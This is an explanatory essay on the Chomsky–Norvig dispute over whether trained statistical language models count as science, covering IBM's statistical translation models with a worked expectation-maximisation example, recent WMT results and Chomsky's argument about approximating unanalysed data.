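# Chomsky's critique of statistical machine translation and the debate over whether trained models count as science

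## The 2011 exchange and the terms it used

In May 2011 the linguist Noam Chomsky told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that much statistical research on language succeeds only "in a very odd sense of success". In his view, researchers adjust the numbers in a mathematical model until its output resembles a large body of recorded text or speech, and count the resemblance as the achievement. He called this "approximating unanalyzed data" and thought the idea was new in the history of science. Later that month Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, published a long reply arguing that scientists have always fitted models to data and have always valued accurate description alongside explanation.

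People usually retell the dispute using machine translation as the example. The leading translation programs of the time learned to turn French into English from texts that people had already translated, without anyone having to write down the grammar of either language. Chomsky and Norvig disagreed about what a model has to do to count as good science, which is a broader question than whether such a program shows anything about French or English.

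### The panel at MIT

Chomsky spoke on the evening of 3 May 2011, at the opening of "Brains, Minds and Machines", the last of six symposia for MIT's 150th anniversary. The organisers wanted a new round of basic research on intelligence. One of them, Tomaso Poggio, told the audience that the chess computer Deep Blue, Google's search engine and IBM's quiz program Watson each performed at human level in one narrow domain, but that none of them was intelligent. (InfiniteMIT's *Brains, Minds and Machines* has the university's own video and transcript of the welcome and the whole panel.) Hardesty and Trafton (2011) wrote in *Of minds and machines*, their report on the symposium, that "artificial intelligence" then generally meant the technology that focuses cameras or lets callers book flights by voice.

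The psychologist Steven Pinker moderated. The panellists were the biologist Sydney Brenner, the neuroscientist Emilio Bizzi, the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Patrick Winston, and the linguists Barbara Partee and Chomsky. Pinker introduced Chomsky with the starting point of Chomsky's linguistics, that any competent speaker can produce and understand an infinite number of new sentences. A speaker's knowledge must therefore be a finite system that generates sentences, rather than a stored list of them.

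A *generative grammar* is an explicit set of rules of this sort that determines which sentences a language contains and how they are built. A toy example needs only three rules. A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. A noun phrase is "the" plus a noun, optionally followed by "that" and a verb phrase. A verb phrase is either "slept" alone or "chased" followed by a noun phrase. These rules produce "the dog slept" and "the dog that chased the cat slept", and because a noun phrase can contain a verb phrase that contains another noun phrase, they can produce sentences of unlimited length. The rules involve no probabilities, so a string of words either follows from them or does not.

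Against that background, with only minutes left, Pinker put a question to both Chomsky and Minsky. He said that, according to a common narrative, artificial intelligence and cognitive science now relied far more on probabilistic information gathered from enormous amounts of experience, while probabilities had played little part in the classic work, including generative grammar. He left the question unfinished and invited Chomsky to complete it.

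Chomsky began with what had worked, a half of his answer that retellings tend to omit. In the verbatim transcript, Language Log's *Keynote Panel*, he says that the successes he knows of combine statistical analysis with "universal grammar", his term for the basic properties that all human languages share and that he takes to be innate. His example was how a child finds the words in a continuous stream of speech. One could track the transitional probability, the chance that a particular sound comes next given the sounds before it. The next sound is fairly predictable within a word, but the probability drops at the end of a word because almost anything can follow. Chomsky had written in 1955 that these drops would mark the boundaries between words, and assumed this was correct. His former student Charles Yang showed that it was false, because in a language like English the method finds syllables.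 The results get much better with the added constraint that a word has a peak of pitch or stress, and better again with the larger units of pitch and stress into which a sentence falls.

Chomsky then turned to work that applies sophisticated statistics "without any concern for the actual structure of language". Here he used the phrase about unanalysed data, meaning records of events as they happen, with no experiment or simplification to separate their causes. He compared such data to film of bees swarming or of whatever blows past an office window, scenes that a statistician could learn to predict without learning why anything in them happens. He finished by saying that he knew of successes where researchers had combined statistics with properties of language, but of none where they had not. Time had run out, so Minsky did not get to answer.

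Chomsky was criticising the practice of fitting a model to a *corpus* without building in anything about how language is organised, and then treating a close fit as a scientific result. A corpus is a large collection of recorded text or speech, such as the archive of the *Wall Street Journal*. Chomsky named computational cognitive science, the study of the mind through computer models, as the field where this practice had developed, and did not mention translation.

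Chomsky had made this complaint before. In Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*, the linguist Mark Liberman transcribed part of an October 2010 lecture in which Chomsky used both the bees and the falling leaves. Liberman, who had been Chomsky's student, also remembered hearing him in the early 1970s compare linguistic fieldwork to cataloguing the position of every blade of grass on the lawn outside his office.

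### Norvig's essay

The first version of Norvig's essay responded to a *Technology Review* report of 4 May that summarised Chomsky's remarks in a few lines, and it opened by quoting those lines. The essay was online by 28 May, when *Simulated Language* (2011), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, linked to it. Norvig had probably also heard the remarks in person. According to Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky*, Partee told Liberman that she was fairly sure she had seen him in the audience.

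Norvig has kept revising *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, and in the current version he quotes Chomsky from the transcript. Some changes affect only the tone. By 5 June 2011, a reader had noticed that Norvig no longer called Chomsky "a Mystic" but "perhaps a bit of a Mystic". Other changes affect the argument. In a copy from January 2019, Norvig agreed that engineering success "is not the goal or the measure of science", but in the current version he writes "not the sole goal", which concedes less.

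Pinker asked Chomsky about probabilities, but Chomsky answered about statistics. Norvig begins by distinguishing the two.

A *model*, in the mathematical sense, states a relation among quantities. The equation y = mx + b might model a taxi fare, where x is the distance, y the price, m the charge per kilometre and b the charge for getting in. The form of the equation leaves m and b open, and such numbers are called *parameters*. *Training* means setting them from data, for instance by collecting a hundred receipts and choosing the m and b that come closest to all of them. Norvig calls any model "modified or trained by the input of data points" a *statistical model*, so the term means the same as "trained model".

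A *probabilistic model* gives a probability to each possible outcome instead of naming one. The taxi model is statistical but not probabilistic, since it gives a single price for each distance. Norvig puts Newton's law of gravitation in the same class, because physicists estimate its constant from experiments. A model of a fair die that gives each face a one-in-six chance is probabilistic but not statistical, because writing it down requires no data.

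Most models of language are both probabilistic and trained on data. Norvig's example goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who proposed treating text as a chain in which each word's probability depends on the few words before it. If the vocabulary has 100,000 words and each word's probability depends on the previous two, there are 100,000 × 100,000 possible pairs of preceding words. The model needs a probability for each of 100,000 possible next words after each pair, which makes 10¹⁵ parameters, or a quadrillion. The only feasible way to get them is to count sequences in a corpus, then use a "smoothing" method to give a small probability to sequences the corpus doesn't contain.

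Norvig tests the school spelling rule "I before E except after C" against letter counts from a corpus of a trillion words. "I before E" is right about 79 per cent of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers the accuracy to about 75 per cent, because words like "science" and "society" make *cie* almost three times as common as *cei*. Norvig adds that a much larger table of letter sequences could be ten times more accurate and still offer no concise insight into how spelling works. To offer that insight, a model would need information about sounds, syllables and the languages from which English took its words. He and Chomsky largely agree on this point, but Norvig also claims that such a model could be both trained and probabilistic.

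The essay then answers five claims. Norvig introduces them with "I take Chomsky's points to be the following", and they are his reading of Chomsky's position, put in his own words:

1. Statistical language models have succeeded as engineering, but that is irrelevant to science.
2. Modelling linguistic facts accurately is mere butterfly collecting, and what matters is the principles underneath.
3. Statistical models are incomprehensible and give no insight.
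4. Such a model may simulate behaviour accurately but goes about it the wrong way, since people do not look up the next word in a probability table; they turn a meaning into a tree-shaped sentence structure and the structure into a string of words.
5. There is proof that statistical models cannot learn language, so language must be innate and the modellers are wasting their time.

The second claim is the closest to what Chomsky said that evening. The fourth and fifth do not appear in the transcript, and the fifth fits poorly with his answer, which began by praising a statistical method for finding words. Norvig drew on Chomsky's writing as well as on the panel, and quotes books and papers from 1957 onwards. Liberman, who sided with Norvig on the substance but knew Chomsky's views firsthand, judged Norvig's extrapolation "mostly accurate".

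Norvig concedes something on nearly every point. He agrees that engineering success does not prove a model is scientifically successful, but he counts it as evidence. He accepts that nobody can understand billions of parameters by inspecting them one by one, but says one can study where a model succeeds and fails and how its performance changes with more data. He grants that chains of word probabilities cannot capture all of language, but says the same of tree structures without probabilities. He also agrees that people clearly have some innate capacity for language, though nobody yet knows how it works or whether it serves language alone. He concedes least on the second claim, arguing that the laborious gathering of facts has been the dominant activity in the history of science and that the study of language is no exception.

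Norvig's title comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 described two cultures in statistics. In the first, statisticians assume that a fairly simple process produced the data and estimate its parameters. In the second, they look for any function that predicts new cases well, however complicated, and do not expect its form to match the process in nature. Norvig suspects that Chomsky objects most to this second culture.

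### The 2012 interview

Chomsky came closest to a rejoinder in an interview held in April 2012 and published in *The Atlantic* on 1 November. Katz (2012) recounts the panel and Norvig's reply in the introduction to *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*, but did not ask Chomsky about the essay by name, so there is no point-by-point answer. Chomsky did make his position more precise. "There's nothing wrong with probability theory," he told Katz, and nothing wrong with statistics; the question was what one used them for. He distinguished two concepts of success, closeness to the data and understanding of the principles, and gave tomorrow's weather as another example of something one could predict without understanding. He also softened the historical claim a little, calling the approximation of unanalysed data "sort of a new approach, not totally", with some precedents.

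Much of the interview relies on a distinction from Chomsky's linguistics that explains why a corpus matters so much less to him than to Norvig. *Competence* is what a speaker knows about a language, and *performance* is what the speaker says or understands on a given occasion. Chomsky's example for Katz was "The horse raced past the barn fell". Most people cannot make sense of this sentence when they encounter it, which is a fact about performance. The sentence is nevertheless grammatical, and means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell down, which is a fact about competence. He drew the same distinction in arithmetic. Someone who knows the rules of multiplication can in principle multiply any two numbers, even if they make mistakes in practice.

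A corpus is a record of performance. On Chomsky's view, it can supply evidence about the underlying system, but it is not what a theory should explain, and a model that matches the record perfectly might still have the system wrong. Norvig dismisses this view, describing competence as "what he [Chomsky] imagines that they should do". That is unfair to the distinction, since the horse sentence shows a real gap between what the rules allow and what listeners manage to understand. His more serious worry is that a theorist who can attribute awkward data to performance can protect almost any theory of competence.

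### How translation became the example

From the start, some readers took the 2011 remarks to be about translation. The philosophy blog Conscious Entities took Chomsky to mean that applications like Google Translate reveal nothing about how people use language, and expressed surprise that anyone would disagree. Norvig's essay also suggested this reading, since he cited machine translation, among other fields, as proof that statistical methods had won.

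Eight years later, Chomsky himself made the comparison that stuck, on a podcast that the computer scientist Lex Fridman released on 29 November 2019. Fridman had asked about the limits of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and Chomsky replied that one first had to ask whether the work was engineering or science. His example was a Google parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. He then mentioned that he used Google's translator, and called it "kind of worth having, like a bulldozer". He asked whether it showed anything about human language and answered that it showed nothing. The original recording is on the Artificial Intelligence podcast's *Noam Chomsky* page, where the passage starts at 22:13, and the quotation is from the transcript, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Noam Chomsky*.

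His reasons were about the parser. Its builders, he said, try to describe as many sentences of a corpus correctly as they can, whereas a scientist looks for the few critical cases that would decide a theoretical question. He was less absolute a few minutes later, when Fridman pressed him on whether neural networks might still help the science. Chomsky said they might turn up patterns nobody had noticed. He compared this to studying a language from records after all its speakers have died, which he called "a serious study". By March 2023 he was arguing against ChatGPT, as Bove (2023) reported in *Fortune*.

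## How a statistical translation system works

Statistical machine translation began at IBM in 1987, in a group that had spent fifteen years building computers to take dictation. The group's head, Frederick Jelinek, was an engineer who had nearly become a linguist. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), a lecture on automatic speech recognition and machine translation, he recalled sitting in on Chomsky's classes at MIT in the early 1960s with his wife, a student there, and asking Chomsky about switching to linguistics. His doctoral adviser told him to finish his thesis first.

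### The formula

A dictation program receives a sound signal and has to find the words that the speaker most probably said. Jelinek's group treated translation as the same kind of problem. Given a foreign sentence *f*, the program has to find the English sentence *e* with the highest probability P(e|f), which reads "the probability of e given f". Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, rewrites this as

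P(e|f) = P(e) × P(f|e) / P(f)

The foreign sentence stays the same whichever English sentence the program considers, so P(f) cannot affect the choice. The program therefore looks for the *e* that maximises

P(e) × P(f|e)

The first factor is the probability of the English sentence *e* on its own, which a language model supplies. The second is the probability that someone with *e* in mind would produce the French sentence *f*. As Jelinek put it, the formula works as if a French speaker thinks in English and the thought is translated into French on its way out. The program tries to recover the English original.

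Reversing the question this way divides the work between two models. P(f|e) is higher for English sentences that account for all the foreign words, and P(e) is higher for sentences that read like English. The model behind P(f|e) can be crude about grammar because the language model, which supplies P(e), gives bad English a low probability. The language model also needs only English text, which is far easier to find than translations.

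The group already had language models from its speech work that based each word's probability on the two words before it. According to Jelinek, Stan Petrick, a linguist on the team, had promised to "just make a little grammar" of English and never did, so the computer scientist John Cocke suggested counting word triples instead. The group remained sure that a grammatical model would do better, and in 1987 it commissioned the University of Lancaster to mark the structure of English sentences by hand so that the group could estimate a grammar from them. It also tried adding the parts of speech of the preceding words, but that didn't help.

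To estimate P(f|e), the group needed the same text in two languages. It chose French because it is fairly close to English and because the Canadian parliament published its proceedings, the Hansards, in both languages. None of the researchers spoke French when they started, so they enrolled in a two-week course in New York.

Nobody at IBM had to write down how French corresponds to English, but the system still depended on bilingual people. Human translators had produced one half of every sentence pair in the Hansards, and everything the program learned about French came from their choices. The data were records of people talking, as Chomsky's phrase about unanalysed data suggests, but the translators had already understood each sentence and expressed it in the other language.

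### Learning which words go together

The Hansards pair whole sentences but don't mark which French word goes with which English word. A program could count marked links to get the probability of each word translation, or use those probabilities to work out the most likely links, but it starts with neither. IBM solved this with *expectation maximisation*, a procedure that begins with an uninformative guess at the probabilities and then improves the links and the probabilities in turn.

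The simplest of IBM's models, Model 1, assumes that each word in one sentence comes from some word in the other, and ignores word order completely. Three German phrases with their translations are enough to show how it learns:

- das Haus / the house
- das Buch / the book
- ein Buch / a book

The formula uses the probability of a foreign word given an English one. The arithmetic is easier to follow from German to English, and both directions give the same numbers in this example because each German word occurs in exactly the same pairs as its English partner.

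There are four English words, so the program starts by giving each German word a probability of 0.25 of producing each of them. In each round, for each English word in a pair, the program divides one count among the German words in that pair, in proportion to their current probabilities of producing it. Then, for each German word, it adds up the counts for each English word and divides each sum by the German word's total count to get the new probabilities.

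In the first round all the probabilities are equal, so every count splits in half. "Das" gets half a count for "the" from each of the first two pairs, which makes 1, and half a count each for "house" and "book". Its total is 2, so the probability that "das" gives "the" is now 0.5, and "house" and "book" have 0.25 each.

The second round splits the count for each English word in proportion to the probabilities from the first round, rather than evenly. In "das Buch / the book", "das" gives "the" with probability 0.5 and "Buch" gives "the" with probability 0.25, so "das" receives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3 of the count for "the". In "das Haus / the house", "das" and "Haus" both give "the" with probability 0.5, so each receives half. The count for "das" with "the" is therefore 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6. For "house", "das" receives 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3, and it receives the same for "book". The total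 for "das" is 7/6 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 11/6, so the new probability that it gives "the" is 7/6 divided by 11/6, which is 7/11, or about 0.64.

The splits in full are:

| Pair | English word | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| das Haus / the house | the | das 1/2, Haus 1/2 | das 1/2, Haus 1/2 |
| das Haus / the house | house | das 1/2, Haus 1/2 | das 1/3, Haus 2/3 |
| das Buch / the book | the | das 1/2, Buch 1/2 | das 2/3, Buch 1/3 |
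| das Buch / the book | book | das 1/2, Buch 1/2 | das 1/3, Buch 2/3 |
| ein Buch / a book | a | ein 1/2, Buch 1/2 | ein 2/3, Buch 1/3 |
| ein Buch / a book | book | ein 1/2, Buch 1/2 | ein 1/2, Buch 1/2 |

Adding them up for each German word gives:

| German → English | Count, round 1 | Probability | Count, round 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| das → the | 1 | 1/2 | 7/6 | 7/11 |
| das → house | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/11 |
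| das → book | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/11 |
| Haus → house | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/7 |
| Haus → the | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Buch → book | 1 | 1/2 | 7/6 | 7/11 |
| Buch → the | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/11 |
| Buch → a | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/11 |
| ein → a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/7 |
| ein → book | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/7 |

After a third round, the probability of "das" → "the" is about 0.75, and it approaches 1 with more rounds. The probability of "Haus" → "house" also rises, although "Haus" occurs only once, in a sentence pair that contains both "the" and "house". This happens because the other pairs provide evidence that "das" accounts for most of "the", which leaves "Haus" to account for "house".

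Each round raises the probability that the model gives to the English phrases, given the German ones. Leaving out a constant for sentence length, the probability of all three phrases together starts at 1 in 4,096, rises to 1 in 202 after one round and 1 in 149 after two, and can never exceed 1 in 64. Expectation maximisation optimises only this probability. Correct word correspondences appear because they make the data most probable.

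### What the finished table can and cannot do

Suppose the program now has to translate "ein Haus", which occurs in none of the three pairs. After two rounds, the table gives the English words "a" and "house" a score of 4/49, about 0.08, for producing it. "A" produces "ein" with probability 4/7 and "house" never does, so the average for "ein" is 2/7. The average for "Haus" is also 2/7, and multiplying the two gives 4/49. No other pair of English words scores above 0.03. The program can therefore translate a new phrase by combining word probabilities learned from other phrases. But "house a" also scores 4/49, because Model 1 ignores word order, so the program needs the language model to choose "a house".

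The table holds only words and the probabilities of their translations. It has no phrases, so it cannot record that German "es gibt", literally "it gives", means "there is". It also has no structure, so it does not mark "Haus" as a noun or "das Haus" as a unit that could be the subject of a sentence. Nor does it have meanings. It pairs "Haus" with "house" but has no information about what a house is.

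IBM's later models fixed some of this. Model 2 makes the link between two words depend on their positions in the sentence. Model 3 adds the number of words that each word tends to produce, since German "zum" usually becomes "to the". Model 4 makes each word's position depend on its neighbour's position and on word class. Model 5 removes a flaw that had wasted probability on impossible arrangements, such as two words in the same position. Peter Brown, Stephen and Vincent Della Pietra and Robert Mercer published the whole series in 1993. Even Model 5 has no noun phrases or clauses, so it cannot represent the facts about English that the toy grammar's three rules describe.

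### A hostile review and a rival

The group sent its first results to Coling 1988, the main international conference on computational linguistics. Jelinek's lecture reproduces part of the anonymous review, dated 1 March 1988. The reviewer granted that the mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed a statistical approach to translation in 1949, but wrote that by 1950 everyone had recognised it as mistaken. The reviewer added that "the crude force of computers is not science" and judged the paper beyond the scope of the conference. Jelinek called this a rejection, but the Coling 1988 proceedings include a paper by the group, "A Statistical Approach to Language Translation", so the rejection was evidently not final.

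The reviewer predicted that statistical translation would fail and also made a judgement about science. Within twenty years the prediction had plainly turned out wrong. Good translation can't settle the judgement, which is close to what Chomsky said at MIT 23 years after the review. According to Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, lecture slides by a leading figure in statistical translation, the reviewer's view and Chomsky's were already connected in 1988. Ney wrote that most experts in language processing had accepted Chomsky's 1969 claim that the probability of a sentence is a useless notion, and that Jelinek ignored it.

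In the early 1990s Yorick Wilks, a British researcher who had long argued for building representations of meaning into translation programs, granted that IBM's system, by then called Candide, had done better than sceptics expected. But he pointed out that it still had not beaten SYSTRAN, the leading rule-based system, on texts for which neither had been prepared. SYSTRAN was used by the US Air Force and the European Commission, and people had written and corrected its dictionaries and rules over decades. Wilks expected IBM to need more and more linguistic knowledge to catch up. He compared its method to stone soup, the folk tale in which a traveller claims to be making soup from a stone and gets the villagers to add the vegetables.

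In American government tests from the same years, judges found Candide's English more fluent than SYSTRAN's but its content less faithful to the French. This is roughly what one would expect from the formula when the language model is good and the translation model is a table of words.

### Phrases, neural networks and large language models

Wilks was right that a table of words would not be enough, but the successful approach mostly added more statistics. From about 2003, researchers used the IBM models to link the words in each pair of sentences, then collected every matching sequence of words along with its probability. They called these sequences phrases, though a "phrase" could be any run of words, such as "house that the", even if it wasn't a grammatical unit. A system could now translate "es gibt" directly as "there is". Google's translation service ran on SYSTRAN until 2007, when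 Google replaced it with its own phrase-based system. This was the kind of program people had in mind in 2011.

In 2016 Google changed its system again, to a neural network. The network turns the foreign sentence into lists of numbers and writes the translation one word at a time, giving each possible next word a probability that depends on the whole foreign sentence and the words written so far. It estimates P(e|f) directly, so it needs neither the two separate factors nor the table of words. Researchers still trained these networks on texts paired with human translations. The system Chomsky compared to a bulldozer in his 2019 interview was therefore different from the 2011 system, but his objection did not depend on the difference.

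Large language models also rely less on human translations. Developers train them mainly to predict the next word in enormous quantities of ordinary text in many languages. Users then prompt them to translate, or developers train them further to do it. Dranch (2025) reported in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, slides interpreting that year's main public contest, that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex, all dedicated neural systems, scored below large language models on every task.

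### Translation quality in 2025 and 2026

Translation systems compete in the shared task of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which has run every year since 2006. The organisers collect recent texts, commission human translations, and invite anyone to submit a system. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 60 systems, 36 of them submitted and the rest gathered from language models and online services. Professional annotators marked the errors in each translation for 15 language pairs. The organisers then grouped systems whose scores they could not reliably tell apart.

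Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and beat the other models in 14 language pairs. The human translations reached the top group in only 6 of the 15. Annotators often preferred the machine's version to a professional's, but each text had only one commissioned translation, so the results don't show that machines translated better than the best translators could. The systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, specialist terms and grammatical gender. Fiction was the easiest to translate, and texts transcribed from speech were the hardest, probably because the transcripts contained errors.

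The 2026 contest took place in Budapest, where Coling had printed the IBM group's paper 38 years earlier. The methods have changed greatly since then. Many entries in the programme, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, are teams of language models that draft, criticise and revise. In the University of Amsterdam's entry, a typical one described in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a series of drafts, each with a prompt to refine, and language models then compare the drafts two at a time and vote. Candidate translations are still scored, as they were in 1988, but no longer with a formula that anyone could work by hand. Some entries still use linguists' knowledge. Apertium translates with dictionaries and hand-written rules, and another entry gives a language model explicit linguistic information.

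Automatic measures of translation quality can be unreliable. In 2025, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores for all but one language pair, but human annotators ranked it considerably lower. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, used three automatic measures to pick the best of many candidate translations. One model wrote fluent Russian when asked for Kazakh, and all three measures ranked the Russian first. Without a language check, this method chose a text in the wrong language for 162 of 3,277 documents.

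*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes another automatic judge, which ranked human translators first, with an average place of 1.3, when they had corrected a machine's draft, but mid-table, at 13.3, when they had worked from scratch. Either the corrected drafts were better, or the judge ranks translations higher when they stay close to the wording of the original. The researchers say that only human judgements could settle which explanation is right.

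A second test, *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages, collected from people who had found something that current models get wrong. Each contributor also supplied a correct translation and one or more rules that any good translation must follow. One example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech as a feminine noun, although the men's record shows that the nurses are men.

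On a selection of the hardest text examples, the human translations satisfied the rules about 99 per cent of the time with most of the models used as checkers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 29 models tested, managed about 42 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol about a third, and Google Translate about 2 per cent. These scores are a poor guide to everyday translation, because an example entered the collection only if most of the models on the website failed it and the contributor's own translation passed. Fluent speakers who rated a sample without seeing the rules gave the human versions 81 out of 100 and Gemini's 77. When they could see the rules, they gave 91 and 68, so much of the gap consists of errors that readers miss unless someone points them out.

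Zouhar and colleagues then showed the human-written rules to the models before they translated. The average pass rate rose from 7 per cent to 90, but reached only 13 when the models had to write their own rules first. Part of the improvement with human rules is unsurprising, because some of them state the answer, for instance that "babka" here means a pastry. Still, the models could nearly always produce the right Czech or Hindi once the difficulty was explained, and mostly failed because they did not notice it from the sentence alone.

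## Chomsky's argument that approximating data is not explaining it

Chomsky argued that accurate predictions from a model fitted to data do not amount to scientific success, so better translations would not have answered his complaint. He did not dispute that such models can produce excellent results, and in his examples he expects the model to predict events better than the scientists who study them. He had only a few minutes to explain his reasoning at MIT, but he had given fuller versions of the argument in lectures at Mainz in March 2010 and at Carleton University in April 2011, and he returned to it in the 2012 interview.

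### "Approximating unanalyzed data"

Less than four weeks before the panel, Chomsky (2011) complained in *Language and the Cognitive Science Revolution(s)* of a new notion of science in which an account succeeds to the extent that it approximates unanalysed data.

Chomsky calls data "unanalysed" when the factors that went into it have not been separated. In the October 2010 lecture that Liberman transcribed on Language Log, he spoke of researchers who match a corpus without first doing this, and he gave the limits of human memory as an example of one such factor. English lets a speaker put one clause inside another, so the rules permit "The cat the dog the man owned chased slept", meaning that a man owned a dog, the dog chased a cat and the cat slept. Almost nobody says such sentences, because listeners lose track. A corpus therefore reflects grammar, memory and whatever the speakers happened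 to be talking about. A model can match the corpus more closely by capturing any of these, without distinguishing between them.

At Carleton, Chomsky used mental arithmetic as a comparison. Researchers could collect masses of observations of people multiplying in their heads and fit a model to their answers. The model might predict quite well how often people get 17 × 24 wrong, and even which wrong answers they give, without necessarily containing the rules of multiplication that those people know. Chomsky said he hoped nobody studied arithmetic this way, and complained that researchers applied the new notion of success to almost nothing except language.

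### The argument and its three examples

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Science looks for principles that explain why things happen as they do.
2. Those principles become visible only when scientists idealise, leaving out irrelevant influences, and design experiments that isolate the causes at work.
3. A model fitted to records of ordinary events can predict more such events without revealing any principle.
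4. Much statistical work on language fits models to such records, with no concern for how language is organised.
5. The successes of that work are therefore not scientific successes.

Chomsky used bee research to illustrate his claim about prediction. Bee scientists run experiments, such as making bees fly to an island to find out whether they leave a scent trail. Somebody could instead film many swarms and analyse the films statistically. According to the transcript on Language Log, Chomsky thought this would predict the next swarm better than bee scientists can, but that they wouldn't care because predicting swarms is not their aim. He made the same point about physics, saying that with enough film of leaves blowing outside his office window, a statistician could forecast what would happen next far better than anyone in the physics department.

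Chomsky gave Katz the third example, predicting tomorrow's weather. A forecaster assumes that the weather here will probably be what it was yesterday in Cleveland, adds a guess about the effect of the sun, compares the result with what happens, and keeps adjusting the guesses. The forecasts become pretty good, but meteorologists, Chomsky said, want to understand how the weather works. This example supports his argument less well than the other two, because meteorologists also make forecasts. Researchers have since tried versions of all three.

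The examples show that good predictions do not by themselves prove that anyone has found a principle. Chomsky often draws a stronger conclusion. He told Katz that from ever closer approximations to the *Wall Street Journal* archive "you learn nothing about the language". To support this claim, he would need to show that fitting never reveals a principle, which the examples do not establish.

Norvig accepts the modest conclusion, and *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* illustrates it with an example. When the justices of the US Supreme Court convene, each shakes hands with every other, so *n* justices exchange *n*(*n* − 1)/2 handshakes. The number can also be found in a table that runs from 0 justices to 9 and ends with 28 handshakes for eight and 36 for nine. The table is always right over that range, but if Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give 45 and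 the table would give nothing. Norvig says the formula and the table express the same theory, so any reason for preferring the formula lies outside the theory. But the formula works for ten justices because it reflects the fact that each pair shakes hands once, which is the kind of thing Chomsky wants from a theory.

At Carleton, Chomsky also gave a reason for the stronger conclusion. In "Can eagles that fly swim?", the word "can" goes with "swim", although "fly" is nearer. Chomsky's explanation is that speakers measure distance by structure. "Eagles that fly" is a unit, and "fly" is inside that unit, so "swim" is structurally closer to "can". Many researchers had tried to show that a child could learn this from the statistics of a corpus. Chomsky said that every attempt had failed dramatically and that the field had counted these failures as successes. He added that even success would have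 meant nothing, because the same methods would work equally well on an invented language in which "can" went with the nearest verb in word order. No human language has such a rule, and a method that can learn either rule does not help explain why.

This objection counts against using such a method to explain why languages are alike, but it has less force against using one to explain how a child learns the language they hear. Chomsky separates what speakers know from how they come to know it and why their knowledge takes this form. A general-purpose learner that picked up the English rule from ordinary speech would be one explanation of how speakers come to know that rule.

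### Statistics that Chomsky accepts

Chomsky accepts some uses of statistics in science. Katz asked him about Gregor Mendel, who counted pea plants, noticed regular ratios and inferred units of heredity that nobody could observe. Chomsky replied that Mendel "did the right thing" by letting the theory guide the data and setting aside counts that did not fit. He also accepted statistical comparisons of sick and healthy digestive systems, provided that the biologists making them already understand a good deal about digestion. At Carleton he said that the role of statistical reasoning in learning a language should be a significant area of research, though he thought the results so far were sparse.

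The success he described at MIT, finding the words in a stream of speech, deserves a closer look, because it is his own example of statistics used well. Counted over syllables, the transitional probability from A to B is the number of times that B follows A, divided by the number of times that A occurs:

TP(A→B) = P(AB) / P(A)

In "pretty baby", "pre" leads to "tty" and "ba" leads to "by" fairly often, while many different syllables can follow "tty". Suppose the three probabilities, in order, are 0.6, 0.02 and 0.3 (invented figures). The learner puts a word boundary wherever the probability is lower than the ones on either side, so it correctly separates "tty" from "ba". In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport reported that eight-month-old infants could pick out made-up three-syllable words in this way after two minutes of listening. Tamarin monkeys can do it too, which is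 consistent with Chomsky's remark to Katz that an ape can do much the same statistical analysis as a human infant but never learns a language.

Made-up words in a laboratory are an easy test. In their 2004 paper *Statistics Learning and Universal Grammar*, Gambell and Yang tried the method on real speech from adults to children. They used a pronouncing dictionary to convert 226,178 words of recorded English into 263,660 syllables, then removed the spaces between words but kept the breaks between utterances. They made the task easier by giving the learner perfectly divided syllables and testing it on the same speech that had supplied its probabilities.

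They scored the results by precision, the share of the learner's words that are real words in the right place, and recall, the share of the real words that it found. *Word Segmentation* (Gambell and Yang 2005), a longer version of the study, gives the example of a learner that divides "big bad wolf" into "bigbad" and "wolf". One of its two words is right, so its precision is 1/2, and it found one of the three real words, so its recall is 1/3.

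| Learner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Transitional probabilities alone | 41.6% | 23.3% |
| Transitional probabilities, with at most one main stress per word | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| One main stress per word, plus memory for words already found, and no statistics | 81.5% | 90.1% |

The method did badly on its own because most of the words adults say to children have one syllable. In the recordings, a one-syllable word is followed by another one 85 per cent of the time. "Big bad wolf" needs a boundary in both gaps between its syllables, but two neighbouring gaps cannot each have a lower probability than the other. The method can therefore never mark off a one-syllable word inside a longer utterance, and more data would not help.

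Gambell and Yang then added the rule that a word has only one main stress. Two adjacent stressed syllables must therefore have a boundary between them, so the learner can split "big bad wolf" into three words without any counting. If unstressed syllables come between two stressed ones, the learner puts the boundary where the probability is lowest. Both scores rose above 70 per cent.

So far the study supports what Chomsky told the panel, except in one detail. He said that the method used alone gives syllables in a language like English, but the learner in this study had the syllables from the start, and its mistake was mostly to combine them into units that were too long.

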